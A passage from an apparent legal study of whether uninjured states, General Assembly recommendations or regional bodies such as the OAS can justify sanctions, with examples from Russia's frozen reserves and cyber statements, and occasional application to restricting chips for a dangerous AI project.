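A rule of customary law requires a general practice among states and *opinio juris*, the belief of those states that the law permits or requires the practice. In its 2018 conclusions, the Commission said that lawyers must establish each element separately and may not simply infer the belief from the practice. Opponents of third-party countermeasures say that the practice is ambiguous and that there is little evidence of the belief.

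When senders do explain their sanctions, their explanations often suggest retorsion. In 2021 the United States told a General Assembly committee that states have a sovereign right to determine their economic relations and that sanctions are a legitimate tool of foreign policy. On this view, sanctions need no excuse. The EU regularly states that its sanctions comply with international law but does not say which rule permits them.

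Litigation has not produced clearer statements. When the Russian oil company Rosneft challenged EU sanctions, the European Court of Justice upheld them in 2017 under the security exception in the EU's partnership agreement with Russia. The United States invoked a similar clause against Iran. Neither the EU nor the United States needed to claim a right to break its obligations on another state's behalf.

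The American government does speak of countermeasures when it is plainly the injured party. It used the word in June 2023 for its response to Russian violations of New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the two countries. Over Ukraine, it reportedly argued that allies who had financed Ukraine's economy and army were "specially affected" by Russia's aggression. Jackson and Paddeu point out that this would make them injured states under Article 42 and avoid the debate about third-party countermeasures. But if paying for a victim's defence is enough, almost any state could become an injured state by sending aid.

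Dawidowicz replies that states imposing sanctions have relied on third-party countermeasures in substance. They say they are responding to aggression or grave human rights abuses, and he thinks no other legal category explains the sanctions that broke their obligations. But a government can want to enforce one rule without believing the law allows it to break another to do so. It may think its sanctions are lawful on some other ground, or accept the risk that they are not.

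Both sides can cite the International Court of Justice. In the 1986 Nicaragua case, the Court said that Nicaragua's alleged support for armed groups in neighbouring countries could have justified proportionate countermeasures by the victims, El Salvador, Honduras or Costa Rica, but not by the United States. The passage does not discuss obligations *erga omnes*, so supporters can argue that it does not rule out countermeasures by uninjured states when those obligations are breached. In a later dispute between Nicaragua and Colombia, the Court inferred *opinio juris* from state practice, but that practice was widespread and uniform over a long period.

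States differ in whether they impose sanctions and in which breaches they respond to. In March 2022, 141 states voted for the General Assembly resolution that deplored Russia's aggression, but only a minority of them imposed sanctions. Most states that impose sanctions have been Western, although African and Arab states have sometimes done so too. In the Assembly's legal committee, China, Russia and several African and Asian governments have objected to countermeasures by states that were not injured. States that impose sanctions have also responded to some grave breaches and ignored others, which gives objecting states a reason to see the sanctions as foreign policy rather than law enforcement.

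### What would establish a right

The best evidence for such a right would be sanctions that clearly break an obligation and that no treaty exception covers, imposed by states that publicly claim a right to act for the international community. These states would have to come from several regions. Other states' reactions matter too, but their silence counts as acceptance only if they knew that the sanctioning state was claiming a legal right and had reason to respond. Most governments have had little to respond to, because sanctioning states rarely make the claim. A General Assembly recommendation could add some support if the states voting for it treated such measures as lawful.

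The EU's ban on Russian aircraft comes closer to this standard than most sanctions do. Russia has complained about the ban to the International Civil Aviation Organization, so the EU's members have an occasion to state their justification openly. A ruling that accepted third-party countermeasures would be much stronger evidence than more unexplained sanctions.

Some governments have begun to take a position. In 2022, Italy endorsed the right to take third-party countermeasures. The Netherlands had expressed doubts, but in April 2024 its government accepted advice that it could take them in response to serious breaches of international law. These statements matter, though they are few, because they supply the evidence that was missing in 2001. But a few endorsements, mostly from European states, do not establish a general rule, particularly when China and Russia object. Jackson and Paddeu's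 conclusion that the law "remains uncertain" still fits the evidence.

### Helping an injured state

A state without its own right to take countermeasures might still help a state that has one. Jackson and Paddeu distinguish five ways of doing this. All five are lawful if the helper has an independent right to respond to the same breach. The table shows the legal position if the helper has no such right.

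| Form of collaboration | Example | Position of a helper with no right of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Independent but coordinated action | Two states each confiscate the wrongdoer's assets on their own territory | Unlawful, because each state needs its own justification |
| Secondment | The helper lends a cyber unit that takes orders only from the injured state | Lawful, because the unit's acts count as those of the injured state |
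| Joint conduct | Two states run a naval patrol together and seize a ship | Unlawful, because the operation counts as the helper's act too |
| Assistance | The helper supplies technical expertise for the injured state's own measure | Plausibly lawful, but disputed |
| Proxy countermeasure | The helper freezes assets because the injured state asked it to | Unlawful |

States in a coalition usually coordinate their sanctions but act independently. The table therefore gives little support to a coalition whose members freeze assets or close airspace under their own laws, since agreeing on a common policy does not let them share the injured state's justification.

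Secondment avoids this problem only if the injured state has exclusive direction and control of the seconded unit, and governments rarely give up all control over their soldiers or officials.

The rules on assistance are less settled. Under Article 16, a state is responsible if it knowingly helps another state commit a wrongful act that would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. If the injured state's countermeasure is lawful, there seems to be no wrongful act to assist. Criminal lawyers often reason the same way about someone who helps another person act in self-defence.

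Jackson and Paddeu give two reasons to doubt that uninjured states may join in countermeasures. First, international law tolerates countermeasures because it lacks better means of enforcement, and tolerating them does not require letting other states join in. Second, a state has the right to take countermeasures because of its own injury. They compare this with a parent who may save their own child instead of two strangers' children. The parent's special relationship with the child excuses the choice, but it would not excuse a stranger who helped. If the help itself breaks a promise to the target state, such as to keep its defence information secret, the helping state is in breach anyway.

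A victim's request does not entitle a state to take countermeasures if the wrongdoer did not owe that state the obligation it breached. The Commission's 2000 draft mentioned requests only for states that were owed the obligation. These states were assumed to have a right to act already, and the request limited that right so that they could not intervene in a dispute the victim preferred to settle by other means. One possible precedent for acting on another state's behalf is the sanctions that the European Community's nine members announced against Iran in 1980, after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. A host state normally owes the duty to protect diplomats only to the state that sent them, so the nine had no obvious right of their own to respond. The European External Action Service treats the episode as an early third-party countermeasure, but Jackson and Paddeu doubt that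 it supports a right to act by proxy.

### The dispute over cyber operations

Governments have discussed these questions most openly in statements on how international law applies to cyber operations. A small state may lack the skills to respond to an attack on its networks, while its allies have them. In May 2019 Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, said that her country was "furthering the position" that states not directly injured may take countermeasures to support the victim. France's defence ministry took the opposite view that September, writing that international law does not authorise collective countermeasures and that France therefore could not take them in response to an infringement of another state's rights.

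Later statements have not ended the disagreement. In 2020, New Zealand said it was open to letting victim states request help with proportionate countermeasures in limited circumstances. In 2022, Canada said it did not see enough state practice or *opinio juris* to conclude that international law permits collective cyber countermeasures. It accepted that an injured state may ask for technical or legal assistance, provided that the injured state alone decides how to respond. Also in 2022, the United Kingdom said that states could consider how the law accommodates, or could accommodate, calls for a collective response.

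Poland said in 2022 that custom had developed over the previous two decades to allow states that were not injured to take countermeasures in the general interest, particularly against violations of peremptory norms such as the ban on aggression. Ireland took a similar but more cautious position in July 2023. Denmark wrote in the same month that practice had not settled the question. Costa Rica went further than any of them, claiming that a state may also take countermeasures simply because the injured state asks it to.

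Many cyber attacks break an obligation owed only to the victim, such as respect for its sovereignty. Costa Rica's position would allow allies to help the victim in such a case, but Poland's would not. Governments use the phrase "collective countermeasures" both for responses to breaches that concern every state and for help with a bilateral dispute, which obscures this difference. It is also unclear how far a statement about cyber operations extends to trade or finance. Canada's statement refers to "collective cyber countermeasures", and Canada may hold a different view about sanctions.

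### Russia's central-bank reserves

Western governments tested these rules on a far larger scale when they blocked about $300 billion belonging to Russia's central bank after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. About €210 billion of this is in the EU, mostly at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds and settles securities for financial institutions. On 28 February 2022 the EU prohibited transactions related to managing the central bank's reserves and assets, so no one under EU jurisdiction may move the money, although Russia still owns it.

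If state immunity restrains only courts, this freeze does not violate it and needs no legal excuse. The 2004 UN convention on state immunity, which is not yet in force, covers only measures connected with court proceedings. The European External Action Service found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had acted without treating immunity as an obstacle.

The disagreement comes from different views of what immunity is for. Restraining only courts makes sense if immunity is meant to stop one state from judging another, but not if it is meant to let a state manage its property abroad, since a minister's order does as much damage as a judge's. The International Court of Justice has had few chances to decide the point. In 2019 it held that it lacked jurisdiction over Iran's claims about the immunity of its central bank in the United States. Iran raised the issue again in a later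 case against Canada, which concerns executive and legislative measures as well as judicial ones.

If uninjured states may take countermeasures, a freeze fits the rules well even if immunity applies, because the states that imposed it can lift it when Russia withdraws and pays. G7 leaders have said that the assets will stay immobilised until Russia compensates Ukraine. Article 49 allows countermeasures for that purpose, although the leaders avoid calling the freeze a countermeasure.

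Confiscation is much harder to justify. It would deprive Russia of the money permanently, and the European External Action Service doubted in 2022 that the law on countermeasures could permit an irreversible measure. Supporters answer that Article 49 requires reversibility only "as far as possible" and that Russia owes Ukraine reparation anyway, so the senders could subtract the money from its debt. But a countermeasure is supposed to pressure the wrongdoer to pay, and once the senders have taken the money, they can no longer offer to return it in exchange for compliance.

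The EU and the G7 have so far looked for ways to use the reserves without confiscating them. As Russian securities matured, Euroclear accumulated cash that it could not pay out, and earned interest by investing it. In May 2024 the EU decided to spend the profits on Ukraine. The next month the G7 agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion and to use such profits to repay the loan. The EU maintains that the profits do not belong to Russia's central bank. If that is wrong, the scheme has the same legal problem as confiscation, on a smaller scale.

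In December 2025 the EU indefinitely prohibited the return of the reserves to Russia. Until then it had renewed the freeze every six months, and any member could have blocked a renewal. The European Commission also proposed a "reparations loan", under which the EU would borrow the cash held at Euroclear and lend it to Ukraine. Ukraine would repay the loan only if Russia paid reparations, and Russia would formally keep its claim to the reserves.

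Belgium, which has an investment treaty with Russia, resisted because it feared it might have to cover the money if Russia won a legal challenge. EU leaders instead agreed to raise €90 billion for Ukraine on the financial markets and reserved the right to use the immobilised assets for repayment.

In May 2024, in lawsuits connected with Western sanctions, Russian courts ordered the seizure of assets worth almost €800 million in total from Deutsche Bank, Commerzbank and UniCredit. In December 2025 Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow for about 18 trillion roubles. Euroclear can lose the assets it holds in Russia through a Russian judgment, although such a judgment does not settle what international law permits.

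Ingrid Brunk, an American specialist in central-bank immunity, sees the failure to confiscate as evidence that the rules on immunity and countermeasures forbid it, since she thinks Western governments badly want the money and would otherwise have taken it. Her inference has the same weakness as Dawidowicz's, since it attributes a legal belief to governments that have not clearly stated one. They also had financial reasons to hold back. China, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia reportedly opposed confiscation, and European governments worried that other countries would move their reserves out of the euro.

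## What can the General Assembly authorise?

A coalition that doubts its right to take countermeasures could ask the UN General Assembly to recommend the sanctions it wants to impose. Sanctions backed by a large majority there would be hard to dismiss as a few powerful states serving themselves. The Assembly has urged sanctions many times since 1951, against China, South Africa, Portugal and Israel, among others. Most lawyers accept that it may do so and that no state has to comply. They disagree about whether the recommendation excuses a state that breaks a treaty by complying.

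### The power to recommend

Articles 10, 11 and 14 of the UN Charter allow the General Assembly to recommend measures without first finding that a state has broken the law. The Assembly could therefore recommend that states stop exporting chips to a dangerous AI project even if the project violated no treaty.

Abstentions make the two-thirds majority that Article 18 requires easier to reach, because members that abstain do not count as voting. If 138 of the UN's 193 members vote yes or no and the rest abstain, 92 yes votes are enough.

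Article 12 is a more serious obstacle on paper, but it has lost most of its force. It bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute that the Security Council is dealing with, so a permanent member could in theory block such recommendations by keeping the dispute on the Council's agenda. Johnson (2014), in *Uniting for Peace*, explains that in the early years the Council removed items from its agenda when the Assembly wanted to discuss them. Later the two bodies worked on the same disputes in parallel, and in 2004 the International Court of Justice accepted this practice as consistent with Article 12.

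In a 1962 advisory opinion, *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*, the Court explained what Article 11 means by the "action" that the Assembly must leave to the Council. The Soviet Union and France, among others, had refused to pay for UN peacekeeping forces in Egypt and the Congo. The Assembly itself had created the force in Egypt, and the Soviet Union argued that only the Council could do that.

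The judges held by nine votes to five that the costs were expenses of the UN, which its members must share. They read "action" as coercive or enforcement action, which belongs to the Council alone. Peacekeeping was not such action because the host states had consented to it. The judges also thought that the word "measures" in Article 14 implied some kind of action, so the Assembly could do more than debate.

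Sanctions, unlike peacekeeping, are imposed without the target government's consent, so the opinion leaves their legal position less clear. The Court said that only the Council can *require* enforcement by coercive action against an aggressor. Johnson, a former deputy legal counsel of the UN, concludes that the Assembly may still recommend what he calls voluntary sanctions. *The role of the United Nations General Assembly in advancing accountability* (Ramsden, 2021) describes a stricter reading, under which the Assembly cannot authorise any coercive measures, including economic ones. Even under that reading, the Assembly may urge states to stop trading with a target, but its approval gives them no new legal right.

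### Uniting for Peace and emergency sessions

In June 1950 the Security Council recommended that UN members help South Korea repel an invasion from the North. The Soviet Union could have vetoed this, but it was boycotting the Council because China's seat still belonged to the defeated government of Chiang Kai-shek. When the Soviet representative returned and began to use the veto, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, proposed that the General Assembly take over. The Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution on 3 November 1950, by 52 votes to 5 with 2 abstentions.

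The UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950) applies when there appears to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Security Council from exercising its responsibility for peace and security. The Assembly must then consider the matter immediately, with a view to recommending "collective measures". It may recommend economic measures in any of these three cases, but armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. This difference would matter in a dispute over AI, since a coalition acting before any disaster could allege only a threat.

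If the Assembly is not in session, it can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request. Either a majority of UN members or any nine members of the Council can make the request. The Council's vote to make a request is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it. After Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, eleven Council members voted to call an emergency session, and Russia voted against. The Assembly then deplored the invasion but did not recommend sanctions, so the states that sanctioned Russia acted without an Assembly recommendation or a Council decision.

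Johnson thinks Uniting for Peace has largely outlived its purpose. In 1950 the Assembly met for about three months each autumn, but it is now in session almost all year. It can also recommend sanctions without invoking the resolution. In an ordinary session in November 1986, for example, it asked states to widen the oil embargo against South Africa. Calling an emergency session still signals that a situation is unusually grave. Apart from sending that signal, a coalition would need Uniting for Peace only if the resolution gives the Assembly's recommendations some extra legal force, which Ramsden argues it may.

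### Four calls for sanctions

Assembly for Peace's *Sanctions and Sanctioning Measures* (2024), part of a United Nations University handbook, surveys the General Assembly's practice. Four General Assembly resolutions show what a recommendation can achieve.

| Resolution and target | Votes for, against and abstaining | Main measures urged | Binding Council sanctions on the target afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
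| 500(V), May 1951: China and North Korea | 47–0–8 | Embargo on arms, petroleum and strategic materials | None over the Korean War |
| 1761(XVII), November 1962: South Africa | 67–16–23 | Break diplomatic relations, close ports and airports, boycott goods, stop exports | Arms embargo in 1977 |
| 2107(XX), December 1965: Portugal | 66–26–15 | Break diplomatic relations, close ports and airports, boycott all trade | None |
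| ES-10/24, September 2024: Israel | 124–14–43 | Ban settlement goods, restrict arms transfers, sanction people who maintain the occupation | None |

**China and North Korea.** Chinese troops entered the Korean War in late 1950. On 1 February 1951 the Assembly found that China had engaged in aggression (Assembly for Peace, *Responses to Use of Force*, 2024) and asked a committee to consider further measures. This Additional Measures Committee prepared the embargo that the Assembly adopted in May. The Soviet Union and its allies refused to take part in the vote.

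Each state decided which of its exports the embargo covered. It also had to stop traders from using its territory to evade other states' controls, and to report to the committee within thirty days. The committee reviewed the reports and advised the Assembly on whether to extend or relax the embargo, much as the Security Council's sanctions committees monitor compliance today.

Ramsden cites a 1954 estimate that some forty-five countries complied, when the UN had sixty members. That is a high rate for a voluntary measure, but the recommendation was not the only reason for it. Many of the countries were allies of the United States, which had stopped its own trade with China in December 1950, and several had troops in Korea. The Soviet Union kept supplying China, and the war lasted until July 1953.

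**South Africa.** African and Asian states led the campaign for sanctions over apartheid, and some had imposed their own before the General Assembly first asked for sanctions in a 1962 resolution. The United States, Britain, France and Japan voted against the resolution. In 1963 the Security Council took up part of the Assembly's request and called on states to stop selling arms to South Africa, noting that the resolution reflected world opinion. This call was not binding, and the Council did not make the arms embargo mandatory until 1977.

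The Council never ordered a general trade embargo on South Africa. In April 1981 the United States, Britain and France vetoed four draft resolutions to impose mandatory sanctions over South Africa's rule in Namibia. The Assembly met in emergency session that September and urged states to end all dealings with the country. Western governments adopted substantial economic sanctions in the mid-1980s, but they were responding to unrest in South Africa and campaigns at home as well as to the UN, so it is hard to tell how much two decades of Assembly resolutions contributed.

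**Portugal.** Portugal treated Angola, Mozambique and Portuguese Guinea as provinces and rejected the Assembly's demands that it prepare them for independence. In 1961 the Assembly began asking states to withhold help from Portugal. In 1963 the Security Council asked them not to supply arms that Portugal could use in its African territories. In 1965 the Assembly urged states to break off diplomatic relations and all trade with Portugal.

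Portugal belonged to NATO, and Ramsden notes that arms continued to reach it. The Assembly repeated its demands almost every year and asked the Council to make sanctions mandatory, but the Council did not do so. Portugal gave up its colonies after April 1974, when army officers tired of the colonial wars overthrew the government in Lisbon.

**Israel.** The Assembly called for Israel's "total" isolation in February 1982, after Israel extended its law to the Golan Heights, which it had captured from Syria. It passed a narrower resolution in 2024, after the International Court of Justice found in a July advisory opinion that Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful. The Assembly demanded that Israel leave the territory within twelve months. It asked states to stop importing goods from Israeli settlements, to withhold arms where there were reasonable grounds to suspect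 that Israel might use them in the territory, and to impose travel bans and asset freezes on people and companies that help maintain the occupation.

The United States, by far Israel's largest arms supplier, voted against the resolution, and Germany, the second largest, abstained. Israel did not withdraw by the deadline. Slovenia banned settlement goods in August 2025, and Spain banned both settlement goods and arms trade with Israel the following month. Both governments were also reacting to the war in Gaza and might have acted without the Assembly's request.

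In all four cases, the target's most important suppliers did not vote for the resolution. Winning a two-thirds majority was therefore easier than cutting off the target's supplies. An Assembly call to withhold AI chips could face the same difficulty, because only a few places make the most advanced ones. Taiwan, the most important producer, has no seat in the Assembly.

The Assembly has also become less willing to recommend sanctions. It has recommended few since the campaign against apartheid ended, and it regularly condemns unilateral coercive measures. *An Exploration of the General Assembly's Troubled Relationship with Unilateral Sanctions* (Barber, 2021) argues, however, that these condemnations are easier to reconcile with the Assembly's own recommendations than they appear.

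### Does a recommendation excuse a breach of treaty?

This question arises only for sanctions that break an obligation. A state that followed the 1965 resolution on Portugal, for example, could have broken an aviation agreement by refusing landing rights to Portuguese airlines. If it belonged to the GATT, as Portugal did, boycotting Portuguese goods could have broken that agreement too.

Johnson argues that the Assembly has no power to release states from the Charter's ban on force. He also points out that an Assembly recommendation is not among the six circumstances that the International Law Commission listed as excusing a wrongful act: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. However, his argument depends partly on the ban on force being a peremptory norm, so it does not settle whether the Assembly can excuse the breach of an ordinary commercial treaty.

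Stefan Talmon, a German international lawyer, replied to Johnson in *The Legalizing and Legitimizing Function of UN General Assembly Resolutions* (2014). He agrees that the Assembly can recommend sanctions without invoking Uniting for Peace, citing the measures against Portugal as an example, but he separates making a measure legitimate from making it legal. Ramsden counts him among the writers who think a recommendation cannot change the legal relations between states outside the UN. On this view, a state that breaks a treaty by following the recommendation needs some other excuse, such as a right to take countermeasures.

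Some older authorities support a larger role for the Assembly. In 1948 the American lawyer Blaine Sloan argued that the Assembly could in effect release a state from a treaty by recommending that the state regard it as overtaken by events. Hersch Lauterpacht, a British judge at the International Court of Justice, wrote in 1955 that recommendations may "on proper occasions" give states legal authorisation to act. He did not explain what those occasions were, and the case before him concerned a different question, whether recommendations are binding.

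Ramsden examines four ways a General Assembly recommendation might help a state whose sanctions break a treaty. He writes about atrocities such as genocide, but most of his reasoning also applies to sanctions imposed for other reasons.

**Changed circumstances.** Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may end or suspend a treaty after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do under the treaty. The Netherlands relied on this doctrine when it suspended an aid treaty with Suriname after Surinamese agents killed fifteen political opponents.

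Only a party to a treaty may invoke Article 62, so the Assembly cannot do so for a state. That party must notify the other, and if the other objects, the two must try to settle the dispute peacefully. Ramsden therefore rejects Sloan's claim that an Assembly recommendation can itself release a state from its treaty obligations, but expects a court to treat the recommendation as evidence that circumstances have changed.

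Such evidence would rarely be enough. In the Danube dams case of 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's claim that political, economic and environmental changes had ended its treaty, and said the doctrine should apply only in exceptional cases. The political killings in Suriname were plainly connected to a treaty to support its government, but it would be much harder to show that two states had agreed to admit each other's airlines on the understanding that neither would train a dangerous AI model.

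A General Assembly recommendation could help to prove that the conditions for countermeasures are met. If the Assembly finds that the target has broken the law and recommends particular sanctions, Ramsden would presume that the breach occurred and that those sanctions are proportionate. In 1982 the Assembly asked states to withhold arms from Guatemala for as long as serious human rights violations continued. This tied the measure to the end of the breach, as the rules on countermeasures require.

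Ramsden also suggests that the Assembly could coordinate countermeasures by uninjured states over breaches of obligations *erga omnes*. He assumes that such states have the right to act, but governments disagree about this. An Assembly finding that a state has committed aggression is good evidence of aggression, but it does not show that Canada or Japan may suspend its own treaties in response.

A two-thirds vote on the breach and on the measures would still provide some of the international control over third-party countermeasures that Algeria and Poland had asked for. In *Extraterritorial Sanctions in Response to Global Security Challenges*, Franchini similarly combines recommendations and countermeasures. He argues that sanctions with effects beyond the sender's territory may be lawful if they match certain Assembly recommendations, and he relies on countermeasures to fill the gap in the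 UN's own powers.

When a state seriously breaches a peremptory norm, other states must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it. This duty sometimes requires them to end particular dealings, so they may not need permission to do so. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Assembly declared the referendum held there invalid and called on states to avoid dealings that might imply recognition.

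The 2024 resolution's ban on settlement goods fits this reasoning well. The Court had already advised that states must not help to maintain Israel's presence in the territory, and buying goods from the settlements arguably helps to maintain it. The Assembly was therefore largely spelling out an existing duty. That duty would provide less support for stopping all trade with Israel, because most Israeli exports have no connection with the settlements.

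Non-recognition has mostly concerned claims to territory, statehood or government, which other states can refuse to accept. Ramsden doubts that it suits most atrocities, since a massacre does not usually produce a legal claim of that kind. Training an AI model does not produce such a claim either, and no court has found that training one breaches a peremptory norm.

The most ambitious argument is that an Assembly recommendation can authorise sanctions under the Charter with the same effect as a Council decision. Article 103 lets Council-ordered sanctions override other treaties, but it refers only to members' "obligations" under the Charter. A recommendation creates no obligation, so Article 103 does not seem to cover it.

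But the Council often authorises states to act without obliging them to, and lawyers generally accept that Article 103 protects those states as well. Britain's highest court took this view in 2007, in a case about a man British forces had detained in Iraq. Article 103 therefore applies more broadly than its wording suggests, so one could argue that it also protects states acting with the Assembly's authorisation.

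Ramsden finds the best basis for this in the 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution. On a broad reading, the Assembly used it to take over some of the Council's powers when a veto blocks the Council. He points to the Assembly's support for a unified and democratic Korea, which went beyond defending the South. He also cites the Collective Measures Committee, which the Assembly created to develop Uniting for Peace. In 1951 the committee wrote that states carrying out UN collective measures, including recommended ones, "should not be subjected to legal liabilities under treaties". The Assembly later endorsed the committee's work on embargoes.

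This evidence is thin. The word "should" suggests that the committee was proposing a rule, and states would have had less reason to ask for protection if recommendations already provided it. Ramsden concedes that the Assembly has rarely authorised sanctions and that Korea is still the main example. Twelve years after Uniting for Peace, the Court reserved coercive action to the Council in *Certain Expenses*.

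Another objection is that letting the Assembly override treaties after a veto would in effect amend the Charter, and Article 108 requires all five permanent members to ratify any amendment. Much of the veto's effect would have been removed by a vote that the Soviet Union opposed. Supporters can reply that practice has changed the Charter before, as it did with Article 12. But the permanent members went along with that change, and at least some of them would resist this one.

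Ramsden concludes that recommendations do not automatically release states from conflicting obligations, but he thinks a widely supported resolution would create a very strong presumption that the sanctions are lawful. That presumption goes too far for a coalition whose members have no recognised right to take countermeasures, because agreement on the facts would not give them that right. Talmon's view fits the practice better.

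### Where a recommendation helps

An Assembly recommendation may be more useful for answering the claim that sanctions are unlawful coercion. *The Law of Economic Sanctions* describes an expert group's proposal for a general ban on economic coercion, with exceptions, including one for sanctions that the Assembly recommends by consensus or by large majorities over a period of time. The sanctions campaign against apartheid would qualify, but sanctions over an AI programme would not if they rested on a single close vote.

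An Assembly resolution can also serve as evidence in a trade dispute. In 2019, a WTO panel decided that there was an emergency between Russia and Ukraine, and noted that the General Assembly had recognised the situation as involving armed conflict. A coalition that banned imports from a state with a dangerous AI programme could similarly cite an Assembly resolution to show that other governments also regarded the situation as an emergency. This would be weaker evidence, because the Assembly would be predicting a danger, whereas in Ukraine it was describing a war that had already begun.

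## Do treaties and regional organisations give a coalition firmer authority?

A target's consent can excuse a state that breaks a treaty with it, but a General Assembly recommendation does not. Under Article 20 of the International Law Commission's articles, an act does not wrong a state that validly consented to it. A state can consent in advance by joining an organisation whose rules let members suspend trade with a rule-breaker. However, the states a coalition most wants to restrain may refuse to join, or may leave.

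### What members agree to

The United States and the Latin American states gave this kind of consent in the 1947 Inter-American Treaty of Reciprocal Assistance, or Rio Treaty. They agreed that their foreign ministers would meet to choose measures if aggression or some other event endangered the peace of the Americas. Article 8 lists the available measures, which range from recalling ambassadors, through a partial or complete break in economic relations, to armed force ("The World and Japan" Database, 1947).

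Two-thirds of the members can adopt such measures, and the decision also binds those that voted against it. According to the reference entry *Inter-American Treaty of Reciprocal Assistance*, the only exception is that no state has to use force without its consent. During the drafting, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Panama and the United States proposed that decisions bind only the states that supported them. The final text was stricter, so each member accepted that the others could impose sanctions on it and could also require it to sanction another state.

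A state that joins a treaty consents only to the sanctions its text allows. White, in *Countermeasures and Sanctions*, cites the lawyer Denis Alland's point that an organisation's sanctions are justified by its founding treaty, not by general international law. If the treaty allows members to suspend a rule-breaker's vote and they freeze its reserves instead, they need another justification for the freeze.

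### What a treaty can do about outsiders

Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides that a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that is not a party to it without that state's consent. Under Article 35, an obligation binds such a state only if it accepts the obligation expressly and in writing.

McNeill (1975), in *Regional Enforcement Action under the United Nations Charter*, traces the rule through earlier cases. In 1923 the League of Nations asked the Permanent Court of International Justice for an opinion on a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia over Eastern Carelia. Russia, which did not belong to the League, refused to take part. The Court declined to give the opinion because no state has to submit its disputes to a settlement procedure it has not accepted. States outside the UN later took the same view of the Security Council's sanctions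 on Southern Rhodesia. Switzerland told the Council that as a neutral state it could not submit to them. West Germany applied similar measures but pointed out that it was not a UN member.

The parties to a treaty may still promise one another to treat outsiders in a certain way. If ten states agree to sell advanced chips only to members, the agreement binds the ten and requires nothing of anyone else. But under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, when two states share an older treaty and only one of them joins a newer one, the older treaty governs their relations. So if the ten and an outsider all belong to the WTO, the ten must still show that WTO rules allow them to refuse to sell to it.

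### Does Article 53 forbid regional economic sanctions?

Article 53 of the UN Charter bars regional arrangements or agencies from taking "enforcement action" without the Security Council's authorisation. If that phrase includes economic sanctions, a permanent member can veto a regional organisation's sanctions even when the target has agreed to them.

The Security Council first debated whether regional organisations need its permission to impose sanctions in 1960. Venezuela had accused the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo of complicity in an attempt to kill its president, Rómulo Betancourt. On 20 August the foreign ministers of the Organization of American States (OAS), acting under the Rio Treaty, agreed to break off diplomatic relations with the Dominican Republic and partly interrupt economic relations. They reported this to the Council but did not ask for its permission.

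The Soviet Union then proposed that the Council approve the sanctions under Article 53. It had no sympathy for Trujillo, but if regional sanctions needed the Council's approval, it could veto later ones. Time magazine warned that the proposal could set a precedent for UN intervention in the OAS and in the Western alliances NATO and SEATO.

The United Nations' *Repertoire 3rd Supplement (1959-1963)* summarises the arguments over whether sanctions short of force are "enforcement action" under Article 53. The Soviet delegate considered breaks in economic and diplomatic relations to be enforcement measures because Article 41 lists them. Poland added that the Charter gives no regional body the right to use force, so "enforcement action" in Article 53 would be meaningless unless it referred to sanctions short of force.

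Britain replied that any sovereign state could break off relations and trade, and that states could do together what each could do alone. It thought Article 53 covered only force that would be illegal without the Council's authority. Argentina and Venezuela also confined the article to armed force. France objected on procedural grounds that the Council could not authorise action already taken.

In the UN Security Council's *894th Meeting* (1960), Claude Corea of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, questioned the British argument. He accepted that a state acting alone may cut diplomatic ties without permission, but suggested that when it acts as a member of a regional organisation, its rights might merge with those of the organisation, which is subject to Article 53. He thought the article probably covered economic and diplomatic measures too, though he was willing to follow the Latin American governments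 in this case.

The Security Council voted nine to none, with two abstentions, for a resolution that only took note of the OAS decision. In January 1961 the OAS Council extended the sanctions to petroleum, trucks and spare parts, and again only informed the Security Council, according to the UN Security Council's *Letter Dated 24 January 1961 from the Secretary General* (1961). The OAS lifted the sanctions after sixteen months, by which time Trujillo had been assassinated. *Time* reported that members had kept them in place after his death to warn his successors against a new dictatorship.

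Cuba raised Article 53 again in 1962. That January, at Punta del Este in Uruguay, the OAS had excluded Cuba's government and suspended arms trade with the island. Cuba asked the Security Council to seek an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice on questions including whether "enforcement action" covers the measures in Article 41. The Council rejected that question by seven votes to four, then rejected the rest of the request.

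The United States said that by taking note of the sanctions on the Dominican Republic in its 1960 resolution, the Council had rejected the Soviet reading. The Soviet Union said that the Council had approved the sanctions and had therefore used its power under Article 53. The wording supports neither claim very well, and the Court did not rule on the question because the Council voted in 1962 against consulting it.

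Later practice is better evidence. The OAS urged a trade embargo on Haiti after a coup in 1991, and the Security Council made an embargo binding in 1993 without criticising the OAS for acting first. White also cites the EU's measures against Yugoslavia in the 1990s and concludes that Article 53 does not cover non-military sanctions. His view is the stronger one because regional bodies have imposed such sanctions without the Council's authorisation for six decades, although critics of unilateral coercive measures still rely on the article.

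McNeill argues that regional bodies may never take enforcement action against a non-member without the Council's authorisation. His main example is the American naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962, which stopped a Soviet ship. A blockade involves force, so his conclusion does not settle whether a regional body needs authorisation just to ban trade with a non-member.

An ad hoc coalition may fall outside Article 53. IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs, notes that the Charter does not define "regional arrangements or agencies". A group made up of the United States, Japan and several European countries, with no common region or standing organisation, would be hard to describe as either.

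Escaping Article 53 removes a prohibition but does not release a coalition's members from promises to keep trading.

A binding regional decision does not guarantee that members will comply. In July 1964, after investigators found that Cuba had supplied an arms cache in Venezuela, the OAS told its members to cut diplomatic relations, almost all trade and sea transport with Cuba. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, fifteen states voted in favour, while Bolivia, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay voted against. Mexico kept its embassy in Havana open despite its duty under the Rio Treaty, and the OAS did not punish it.

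### ECOWAS and Niger

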